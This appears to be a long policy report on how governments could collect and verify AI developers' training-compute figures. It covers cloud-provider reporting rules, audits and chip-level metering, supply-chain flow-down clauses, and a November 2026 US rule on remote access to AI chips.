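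The rule also allowed earlier notice, because signing the contract could trigger the report. A provider that agreed in March to host a run starting in September would have to report it in March or early April. If a run began below the technical conditions for a covered model and new training plans later took it above them, the provider would have to report it then. An American company's investment in a foreign developer could also require a report if the company paid partly in cloud credits and had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

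The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A provider that failed to report a $140 million rental could therefore face a civil penalty of up to $280 million. A deliberate violation could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are far larger than those developers would have faced under the September proposal.

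### Objections to the rule and its present status

Providers' main practical problem was that the proposal didn't say how large a model had to be to be covered. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models, and that the Secretary of Commerce would publish the technical details later. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that providers would have to decide whether a customer might be training a covered model. They would also need the customer's help to report several details, such as the customer's past security breaches.

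Before the agency published its proposal, critics had argued that the broader identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, as one source of these criticisms. The objections apply much more strongly to checking every foreign customer, including somebody renting one small server, than to checking the few who rent tens of thousands of AI chips.

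The two parts of the rule now have different legal positions. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the identity checks to President Trump's order of January 2021 and the reports on AI training to President Biden's order of October 2023. A White House notice of March 2026 continued the national emergency over cyberattacks on which the 2021 order depends. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still finalize the identity-check requirement, but Trump has revoked Biden's order. AGORA listed the whole rule as proposed, not final, in May 2026.

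### California's attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters, using the same size threshold as Biden's order. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

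The bill covered American as well as foreign customers, while the federal proposal covered only foreign ones. But operators wouldn't have had to report training runs automatically. They would have kept records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general on request, so officials would have needed another way to learn which customers to ask about. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, which California passed the following year, has no equivalent duties for cluster operators.

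### Would a provider volunteer?

Microsoft was an early supporter of KYC checks across the industry. Egan and Heim report that it called for them in its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and that its president, Brad Smith, argued that they would make AI developers more accountable. However, neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Accord of September 2026 contains a promise by a company to report on its own customers.

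A provider has good commercial reasons not to be the first to report on its customers. They could move to a competitor that asked fewer questions, and the provider might need to change its contracts before it could share their information voluntarily. A promise by all the large providers, or a law, would reduce the risk of losing customers.

### Customer confidentiality

Cloud customers trust their providers with valuable secrets, and providers promise not to look at them. Heim and colleagues say the usual terms let providers access customer data only with permission, when needed to keep the system working, or when the law requires it. A duty to inspect code or training data would undermine this arrangement, and Heim and colleagues reject such a duty.

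A provider can report a customer's chip-hours without reading any of the customer's data. A rival could still use the report to work out a new model's cost and likely launch date, so it makes sense to limit who receives the report and how much it contains. Officials interested in training compute need the customer's name, the dates, the chips used and the estimated total compute. They don't need a minute-by-minute record of network traffic, which might expose details of how the developer trains its models.

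Privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and the customers in question are a small number of large companies. Reporting would still involve some personal details, such as owners' names and home addresses, but officials could leave most of these with the provider unless they had a reason to ask for them.

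Foreign customers have a more serious reason to object. A European developer may not want the US government to have its training plans, since the government could be tempted to use them to help American companies or its intelligence agencies. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the customer's home country, if it is an ally, and the two governments could then share some of the information. This seems a fair compromise, though it would be slower and would require each ally to have an office able to handle the reports.

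### Reporting on a competitor

Some cloud providers have a financial interest in one AI developer and rent chips to others. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, for example, so a rival of OpenAI that rented chips from Microsoft might worry that Microsoft could pass the rival's training plans to OpenAI, or exaggerate the size of the rival's training run to attract regulators' attention.

Much of this risk exists without any reporting. Microsoft already knows how many chips the rival has rented and when, because it bills for them. A reporting duty would also give Microsoft the customer's explanation of what it is doing, which may be the most sensitive part. The customer could instead send that explanation directly to the government, and the provider would report only its own records. The customer should also receive a copy of the provider's report so that it can correct mistakes.

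Heim and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which a provider protects a developer it has invested in. Both companies profit if the developer moves quickly, so both might prefer to understate a training run or not report it. The proposed remedies include outside inspections, whistleblower protection, and rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing providers, which could lose their licences for false reporting. These measures would be a heavy burden for one compute figure, but they make more sense if governments also rely on providers to stop dangerous training runs.

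### Developers with their own chips, or several providers

A developer that trains in its own data center has no cloud provider to report on it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their computing power internally, so that nobody could avoid them by claiming to have no customer. This would close the legal gap, but the company would be reporting on itself. A regulator would need inspections or whistleblowers to get the independent view an outside provider can offer.

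Other developers rent from several providers, often for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP from one provider and 5 × 10^25 FLOP from another. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but if providers report only customers that use more than 10^26 FLOP with them, neither will report this developer.

Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to evade a threshold by splitting training among providers. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to use more than ten providers. This is a good argument about very large runs, but two providers are enough to evade the threshold with a model just above it.

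The best way to add up a customer's compute across providers is to send all the reports to one office. Providers would have to report use below the threshold, perhaps from 10^25 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26, and identify customers in the same way, for example by tax number and ultimate owner. Companies with their own data centers would report their internal use to the same office. Since a few companies hold most of the world's AI compute, a small number of reports could cover most of it. The office still couldn't tell whether two jobs had produced one model or two, so it would have to ask the developer.

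Providers could also compare customer lists, but competitors that exchange such information may break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish guidance on what is allowed, and note that the authorities have already said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. The two providers in the example could use it to identify their shared customer, and then report that customer's combined use.

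## Can a reported figure be checked without exposing trade secrets?

A regulator can catch a large misstatement by comparing the developer's reported total with the chip-hours its cloud provider billed, without seeing the model, the data or the code. Closer checks need either an auditor inside the company or chips that sign records of their own activity, and such chips are still years away. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

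### Comparing the report with the bill

A hypothetical developer rents H100 chips from a single provider, which bills it for 60 million chip-hours over six months. The developer says 36 million went into its final training run, 18 million into experiments and 6 million into other work. At 40% utilisation of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, the final run comes to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows four totals the developer might report for that run.

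| Reported total (invented) | Provider's estimate ÷ reported total | Utilisation this implies | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 | 36% | Accept it |
| 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 | 27% | Accept it, perhaps after a question |
| 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 | 19% | Ask for a documented explanation |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 | 7% | Investigate |

Erben and colleagues found that the two counting methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a 1.5-fold gap is ordinary measurement error. A twofold gap can still have an innocent explanation. The provider may have used the peak speed for the wrong number format, or the run may have had long breakdowns, and the developer should have records of either. The last total is very hard to explain, because at $2 per chip-hour the developer would have paid $72 million for work that should have cost about $13 million. That total also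 falls just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The comparison depends on the developer itemising its hours, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends. All 60 million chip-hours would come to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the honest total of 4.6 × 10^25, and a regulator with only those two numbers couldn't tell whether the gap came from experiments or concealment. The itemised hours reveal how the developer divides its compute, so they should stay confidential.

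A dishonest developer would do better to lie about the hours. It could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP and claim that the final run took only 6.3 million chip-hours, which implies a normal utilisation of 40%, and that most of the other billed hours went to experiments. The bill can't disprove this, because it only sets an upper limit on the computing the customer did with that provider. The provider's network records might help. A run of 36 million chip-hours could be 20,000 chips working together for 75 days, which doesn't look like a collection of small experiments. Providers should therefore report a customer's largest single jobs as well as its total hours.

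This check is the closest to being ready. Heim and colleagues judged it feasible in 2024, and Ansari classes billing records as usable now. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for US export enforcement in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Twice a year, each provider would calculate the FLOP it had supplied to each customer, assuming a default utilisation where it had no measurement, and send the results to the government or an accredited auditor. They rate the procedure's effectiveness as medium. The procedure remains a proposal, and as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access.

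The comparison could also start before training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that, before supplying chips, providers confirm that the developer has notified the government. This would catch a developer that failed to report at all, but only if it rented its chips.

### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without the developer's help or access to its trade secrets. Epoch AI and others routinely publish such estimates, but the errors are large. If Epoch AI estimated the invented model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores, its average error of a factor of 2.2 would give a range from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate would make a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP look suspicious, but it couldn't show whether the model was above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York.

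Public facts about hardware mostly give an upper limit on training compute. If satellite images and company announcements point to 100,000 H100s at one site, those chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A developer that reports 5 × 10^25 for a model trained there may be understating the figure or may have used most of the chips to serve customers. Electricity data has the same weakness. Ansari found no published study of how often observers relying on power readings mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

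Many estimates also start from the company's own public statements, as the one for Grok 4 did. A company that gave the regulator a false figure could make matching public claims. Sastry and colleagues consider public information useful for identifying which companies have a lot of compute, but too coarse to rely on alone.

### An auditor who sees the records

An auditor can find out what the 36 million chip-hours were used for. With the model's design, token count, training logs and invoices, the auditor can repeat the calculation and publish only a conclusion, such as that the reported total is accurate to within 30%. Rivals would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model.

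*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) raised the question of who should see compute reports and suggested that auditors or other independent verifiers could play a role. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a full system of safety and security audits, and they list compute allocation among the confidential information auditors should be able to see. To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full audit report, while the public could get a summary.

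Checking one total is easier than showing that the developer has no unreported model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for the harder task, called compute accounting. The auditor confirms what most of the chips were doing, until too few chip-hours remain for a run above the threshold. Suppose the auditor has confirmed the invented developer's final run and its experiments, which leaves 6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. At 50%, it is enough for 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. To rule out a model above the threshold at 50% utilisation, the auditor would have to account for roughly another 400,000 chip-hours.

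Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also hide work inside a declared run by passing off secret computation as the repeated calculations that save memory. When a run repeats every forward pass, the repeats make up a quarter of its operations. If the hypothetical developer only pretended to do them, it could free the equivalent of 9 million chip-hours, enough to train a second model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor would have to read the code or watch it run to notice.

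An audit can show that a reported figure matches the records the auditor saw, but not that those records are genuine or complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that current practice reaches only the lowest. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Physical inspection doesn't fully solve the problem either, even though a server is much harder to fake than a training log. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm.

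Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A basic compute audit can use existing technology, but it needs an agreed counting method and a body to accredit auditors. The September 2026 Accord doesn't include checking a compute total among its auditors' tasks.

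### Re-running a sample

An inspector can also test a training record by repeating small parts of the run. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between. For each copy, it gives the inspector a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector later picks some intervals at random, trains from the saved weights on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

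An inspector can reduce the compute needed for a check by repeating only a random sample of the run's intervals. Repeating 100 of 10,000 intervals takes about 1% of the original compute. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, that sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one fake.

But the method is designed to catch a developer that claims training it never did. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would leave out training it did do, and the inspector can't re-run an interval that isn't in the record. The inspector can therefore establish a minimum amount of compute by re-running intervals and a maximum from the provider's bill. Using both is more useful because each job the inspector confirms leaves fewer of the billed chip-hours for a hidden job.

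Commercial uses of this method also address suspicions that a provider has done too little work. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes VeriML, which checks a sample of training steps so that customers pay fairly for outsourced computing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which lets a customer check the fine-tuning of a model that the provider keeps secret. The customer chooses which layers and training steps to check, and a protected part of the processor repeats those calculations.

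These are research systems, and Ansari judges that proof of training for frontier models still needs research and development. The inspector also needs a computer that won't leak the weights. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing infrastructure shared between rival states "a tall order". A national regulator has an easier task, since its inspector could do the re-running on the developer's premises.

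### Records signed by the chips

Chips could one day let a developer prove how much compute it used without showing anyone the work. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the steps:

1. Each chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the regulator receives the public key before training starts.
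2. A meter on the chip records its activity, for example by counting clock cycles.
3. The chip uses its private key to sign the measurement.
4. The regulator uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

If each of 20,000 chips signed a count of its operations, the regulator could add up the counts without learning anything about the model's design or data. But the total would include repeated calculations and failed runs, and it wouldn't show which model the operations belonged to.

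Selective reporting is a more serious problem. A developer that withheld the records of 5,000 of its 20,000 chips would lower its total by a quarter, and every remaining signature would still be valid. O'Gara and colleagues would address this by also verifying which chips were connected to one another during training, which is harder if a developer spreads one run over several sites. The developer might also tamper with the meter itself, so that the chip signs a false count.

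Parts of such a system exist, such as the H100's counters for its operations. Ansari considers these weak evidence against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, but suggests adapting them for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have one. If chip makers started now, that would be between about 2032 and 2034. Even this may be optimistic for agreements between rival states, for which experts' estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

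*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also discusses how to prove which chips trained a model and for how long. It warns that some versions of the technology could give a government far-reaching control over AI chips. A system that does nothing except let the chips' owner volunteer a signed record would avoid much of this danger, but a developer with something to hide could decline to use it.

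### The case against collecting the figures

Spies or departing staff could take the figures from a regulator, and Sastry and colleagues warn that rivals could also learn from the reports how to advance. A company or country that knew what had worked elsewhere might reproduce it faster than it could have developed it alone. They note that only a few of a developer's employees may know some of the details a regulator would want. A leak could also intensify competition between developers and make them less willing to cooperate with regulators, in which case reporting would have made AI harder to govern.

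The risk to trade secrets depends on what the regulator collects. The total reveals little beyond the cost of the run. The token count, the model's design, the number format and the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning are more sensitive, but an auditor needs them to check the total. The best solution is to leave these details with the developer and let the auditor inspect them there. The regulator would keep only the total, the dates and the auditor's conclusion. It also need not record the chips' location in the same file, since that could help someone planning an attack.

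Not collecting the figures is also risky. Sastry and colleagues compare the situation to the Cold War "missile gap," when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure in the United States to build more. Governments that have to guess at one another's AI projects could make the same mistake.

Four measures would reduce the remaining risk:

Sastry and colleagues recommend secure channels and tight limits on what a regulator collects and who can see it. Their most restrictive idea is a technical system that shows the regulator only whether a developer has complied. An auditor could already report only whether a figure exceeds a threshold, which would be enough to apply a law but would give forecasters much less information than the figure itself. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would also help protect secrets when staff leave.

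If a research institute, rather than the regulator, held every developer's exact figures, spies would target the institute instead. It would be safer for each developer's auditor to hold only that client's figures, because a thief would have to break into several organisations to get them all. But then nobody could easily compare developers, and some auditors may have worse security than a government.

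A developer could publish a range instead of an exact total, for example 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, or 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a rival could infer from the middle band that the training run cost between about $42 million and $140 million. Outside estimates often reveal nearly as much, so bands of this width would do most developers little harm. The edges of the bands should match the legal thresholds. A developer close to an edge could still report the more convenient band, so the regulator should receive the exact figure.

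A developer could wait, say, a year after a model's release to publish its exact compute total. Training compute grows so quickly that the newest runs would probably be much larger by then, so rivals would gain little from the figure. Researchers could still use it to study trends and correct their estimates. The public would get no early warning, so a delay makes sense only if the regulator has already received the figure in confidence.

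### Public or confidential?

Whether a figure is reported publicly or confidentially affects who can notice that it is false. A regulator can compare a confidential figure with provider records that the public never sees. Outsiders have fewer records, but they are more numerous and include rivals and the developer's own staff. An engineer who worked on a training run might recognise a false total if the company published it, whereas only the regulator and the few people who prepared the report would see a confidential one.

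| Form of reporting | What outsiders can check | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total, published at release | Whether it fits outside estimates, legal thresholds and what staff know | Rivals learn the approximate cost of the run |
| Band, published at release | Whether the model is above a threshold, and whether the band is badly wrong | Little, if outside estimates are already good |
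| Exact total, published a year later | The same as for an exact total at release, but too late to act on | Little, unless the company still trains at a similar scale |
| Confidential total, with a published audit opinion | Who did the audit and what they concluded | Audit fees, staff time and some risk of a leak |
| Confidential total only | Almost nothing | Some risk of a leak |

A sensible combination would be for developers to give the regulator the exact total, publish a band when they release the model, and publish the exact total a year later. If the total then fell outside the band, anyone could see that the developer had reported the wrong band. Developers would have the best case for an exception when outsiders can't estimate the compute at all, as with OpenAI's o1 and o3, but the public would also learn the most from a band for those models.

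## How could a reporting duty pass along the supply chain?

A government that wants compute figures can start with a company that sells chips or buys models and rely on it to pass the duty to the next company, instead of approaching every developer itself. A supplier can make reporting a condition of sale, a large buyer can refuse to deal with firms that don't report, and chip owners can list their chips in a shared register. A law can also make a supplier answerable for what its customer does. The United States took this last approach in November 2026, when it made companies that supply AI chips to foreign data centers responsible for finding out who uses the chips, though the rule doesn't require anyone to report training compute.

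### Reporting as a condition of sale

A flow-down clause is a contract term that obliges the buyer to accept a duty and pass it on. For training compute, it could work as follows:

1. A chip maker sells its chips on condition that anyone who uses them to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP reports the total to a named government office.
2. The server maker accepts this term and puts it in its contract with the cloud provider.
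3. The cloud provider puts it in its contract with the developer.
4. The developer reports its total and sends the provider the office's receipt.
5. If no receipt arrives, the provider can suspend the service. A provider that ignores the clause risks losing its next delivery of chips.

Passing the duty along by contract needs no new law, and a contract can bind a buyer in Singapore as easily as one in Texas. But a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it. The chip maker usually can't sue the developer, so it depends on the server maker and the cloud provider to enforce a term that benefits neither of them. If each of the three contracts had a 90% chance of containing a clause that somebody enforces, only 73% of developers would be under an enforced duty. The clause would also not cover chips sold before it was introduced. Nvidia doesn't sell Google's own chips, so a clause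 covering those would have to start with the foundry, TSMC, which knows nothing about training runs.

Governments can write such a condition themselves when a sale needs their permission. The US licensing policy of January 2026 for certain chips sold to China, published in the Federal Register, includes a condition that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter therefore gets its licence only if the buyer agrees to check its own users. Governments could also add a condition on reporting training compute, but only for exports that need a licence.

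### What happened with conflict minerals

The United States has tried to make companies pass questions along a much longer supply chain. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act targeted tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves from the mines. Companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the SEC, and need these minerals for their products must ask where the minerals came from and publish what they find.

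A phone maker rarely buys from a mine, so it sends a questionnaire to its component suppliers, who send it to their own suppliers, and so on until it reaches the smelters that turn ore into metal. Most of these companies have no duty under the American law and answer because a customer asks them to.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, examined a sample of the first reports, from 2014. Almost all the companies had asked their suppliers about the minerals' origin. But 67% couldn't determine whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbours, and none could tell whether their purchases had financed armed groups. The GAO also found that the share of companies able to reach at least a preliminary conclusion about the country of origin rose from 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015, then stayed about the same, reaching 53% in 2017.

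The questions passed down the supply chain quickly, but many went unanswered. A standard questionnaire and audits of smelters probably helped with the early improvement. Legal pressure weakened in 2017, when SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the more demanding part of the report. In 2024, the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, which was its purpose.

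Chips should be easier to trace than minerals. A chip can keep a serial number for life, but a smelter melts ore from many mines together, and no test can then show which mine a given gram came from. There are also fewer companies between Nvidia and a developer than between a phone maker and a mine.

The comparison makes reporting on compute look easier than it would be in another way. A mineral's origin doesn't change when somebody sells the metal, but a chip's use can change every week. The information would also have to travel in the opposite direction, from customer to supplier. A phone maker can stop buying from a supplier that doesn't answer, but a compute supplier would be questioning its own customer about a commercially sensitive project, and would lose revenue if it turned the customer away.

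### A buyer that only deals with firms that report

Large customers can create a duty by choosing whom they buy from. A government could do this with training compute:

1. It announces that its agencies will buy AI services only from developers that report their training compute.
2. A developer that wants the contract reports its figures to a central office and receives a certificate.
3. The agency checks the certificate before it signs.
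4. Companies that supply the agency with products built on somebody else's model must show the model developer's certificate, so they have to demand one too.

A body that funds research could pay for university researchers' computing only at cloud providers that report their largest customers.

If the condition covers only the model the agency buys, a developer can sell a small model with a certificate and leave a much larger one unreported. The condition should therefore cover every model the developer trains above the threshold.

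The synthetic DNA industry is a test case for both voluntary screening and this kind of buying rule. Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009, several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check who the customer is and compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

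That is a high share for a voluntary scheme, but a customer that wants to avoid screening can go to the other 20%. Companies that skip screening can also charge less, because screening costs money. In 2024, the White House tried to remove that advantage with a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that declared they screened orders and customers. A provider outside the consortium would then have had to choose between screening and losing those sales.

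The requirement was due to start in late April 2025. In early May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A buying rule needs no new law, so one administration can introduce it quickly and the next can drop it just as quickly. Companies that had spent money on compliance would have reason to hesitate before doing so again.

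Screening also proved unreliable. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. A customer can split an order among DNA makers much as a developer can split a training run among cloud providers, and each supplier then sees only a part that looks harmless.

The comparison with DNA is imperfect because the suppliers see different things and the customers are funded differently. A DNA maker must read a sequence to make it, so it can check the dangerous part of an order before shipping. A cloud provider sees chip-hours and network traffic but normally not the model. Public money pays for a large part of biological research, while private money pays for nearly all of the largest training runs. A developer that spends $140 million on a run might therefore give up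 a small government contract rather than report, though it probably wouldn't give up the chance to sell to the entire federal government.

### A voluntary register of chips

A proposal known as OHGOOD would create a voluntary register of AI chips and their owners. This wouldn't tell anyone how much compute a model took, but it would tell a regulator which companies had enough chips to train a large one. A register of this kind needs several steps to stay accurate:

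1. The chip maker enters each chip's serial number and first buyer.
2. The buyer confirms that it has received the chip and enters the site where it will run.
3. When the owner sells the chip, the seller and the new owner both update the entry.
4. When a chip breaks or wears out, the owner records that it has retired it.
5. The body that keeps the register compares the chips that makers say they sold with the chips that owners say they hold.

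The last step is the most useful. Suppose makers register 2 million H100s and owners confirm 1.8 million. At 40% utilisation, the 200,000 unconfirmed chips could perform about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. So a register that covers 90% of chips can't rule out a secret training run larger than any known one. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, it would have to cover about 98.5% of the chips, leaving no more than about 29,000 unconfirmed.

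This is a worst case, because the missing chips would probably belong to many owners who couldn't easily use them together. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so the register could also cover most of it with few members. But regulators already know about those companies, and an owner with something to hide wouldn't join a voluntary register.

The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the register would list Microsoft or Amazon as the owner. To find out which developer was using the chips, an official would still have to ask the cloud provider.

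Governments could make parts of such a register compulsory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import and power data together would be more informative than ownership alone, though neither would show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

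### The American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that can't legally buy advanced American chips have rented them in other countries, and the US rule of November 2026 targets this practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as operators built data centers there to serve customers in China. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

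The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which companies must obey immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

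The main duty falls on anyone who exports advanced AI chips or passes them on abroad. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, a restricted company access to more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's computing capacity, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips. A restricted company is one headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

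The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count as linked when they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban. Few parts of the rule depend on what the chips are used for, but one exempts computing that a restricted company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A company must file information with BIS to use this exemption, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover systems with generative models.

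### How the questions reach the last customer

In a hypothetical case, a supplier wants to sell 5,000 H100 chips to a data-center operator in Norway. The operator will rent 2,000 of them to a Norwegian cloud firm, which will rent 1,000 of those to a game studio with a parent company in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips together have about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold.

1. The supplier asks the operator how it checks its customers and whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. It keeps a record of the answers.
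2. The operator can't simply reply that its customer is Norwegian, because access through an intermediary counts. It has to ask the cloud firm about its own customers.
3. The cloud firm asks the studio who owns it.
4. The answer travels back to the supplier, which now needs a licence. Alternatively, the operator can make sure that the studio and any other restricted customers stay below the threshold.

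The supplier has no contract with the studio and may never have heard of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers may have to amend their contracts with customers to get the information, and that those customers may have to amend their contracts with their own users. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write flow-down clauses that they would otherwise have had little reason to write.

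The rule also covers customers that work for a restricted company without renting it any chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule's preamble lists customers that train AI models for a restricted company, take part in training them or provide it with models. If the Norwegian cloud firm used the 1,000 chips to train a model for the Shanghai company, the supplier would still need a licence. Providing models is such a broad category that a strict reading could include a European developer that sells a finished chatbot to a Chinese bank, if the developer uses enough chips.

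Perhaps the most important part of the November rule applies when a data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customers. The supplier then has a "red flag", a warning sign that it must resolve before it ships. Until it does, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. US export rules normally depend on what a supplier knows, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that this includes being aware that a restricted use is highly probable. That standard can tempt a supplier to ask as little as possible, which the presumption makes much riskier.

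Suppose the cloud firm in the example won't name its customers. The operator then can't give the supplier a full answer, so the supplier can't safely ship without a licence, and the sale can be delayed. Under conflict-minerals reporting, by contrast, a phone maker whose suppliers didn't answer could usually report that it didn't know and go on selling phones.

The presumption works better against a company that doesn't answer than against one that lies. For example, the studio could set up a Norwegian company with a local director and hide who really owns it. The supplier must keep records of the data center's checks, which would help investigators afterwards. But the supplier would be relying on answers that had passed through two other companies.

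### A duty that stays with the chip

The rule applies beyond the first sale because customers can change after a chip arrives. A supplier that ships covered chips without needing a licence must give the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day, the supplier must explain in it that using the chips to give restricted companies access above the threshold requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

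If the Shanghai-owned studio became a customer a year after delivery, the operator would need its own licence even though the chips hadn't moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The duty applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that bought them second-hand. The rule also removes an exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't end the duty.

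Lawyers had already told data-center operators to expect a duty like this. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, advised companies that only house other people's servers to find out who owns the chips, who uses them and for what. He noted that US export law applies to the hardware permanently. This overcomes a major weakness of a private flow-down clause, which can lapse when a buyer resells the chip and forgets to include it.

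Data centers that were already giving restricted companies a significant amount of computing power must get a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what will happen to a data center whose application is still pending on that date.

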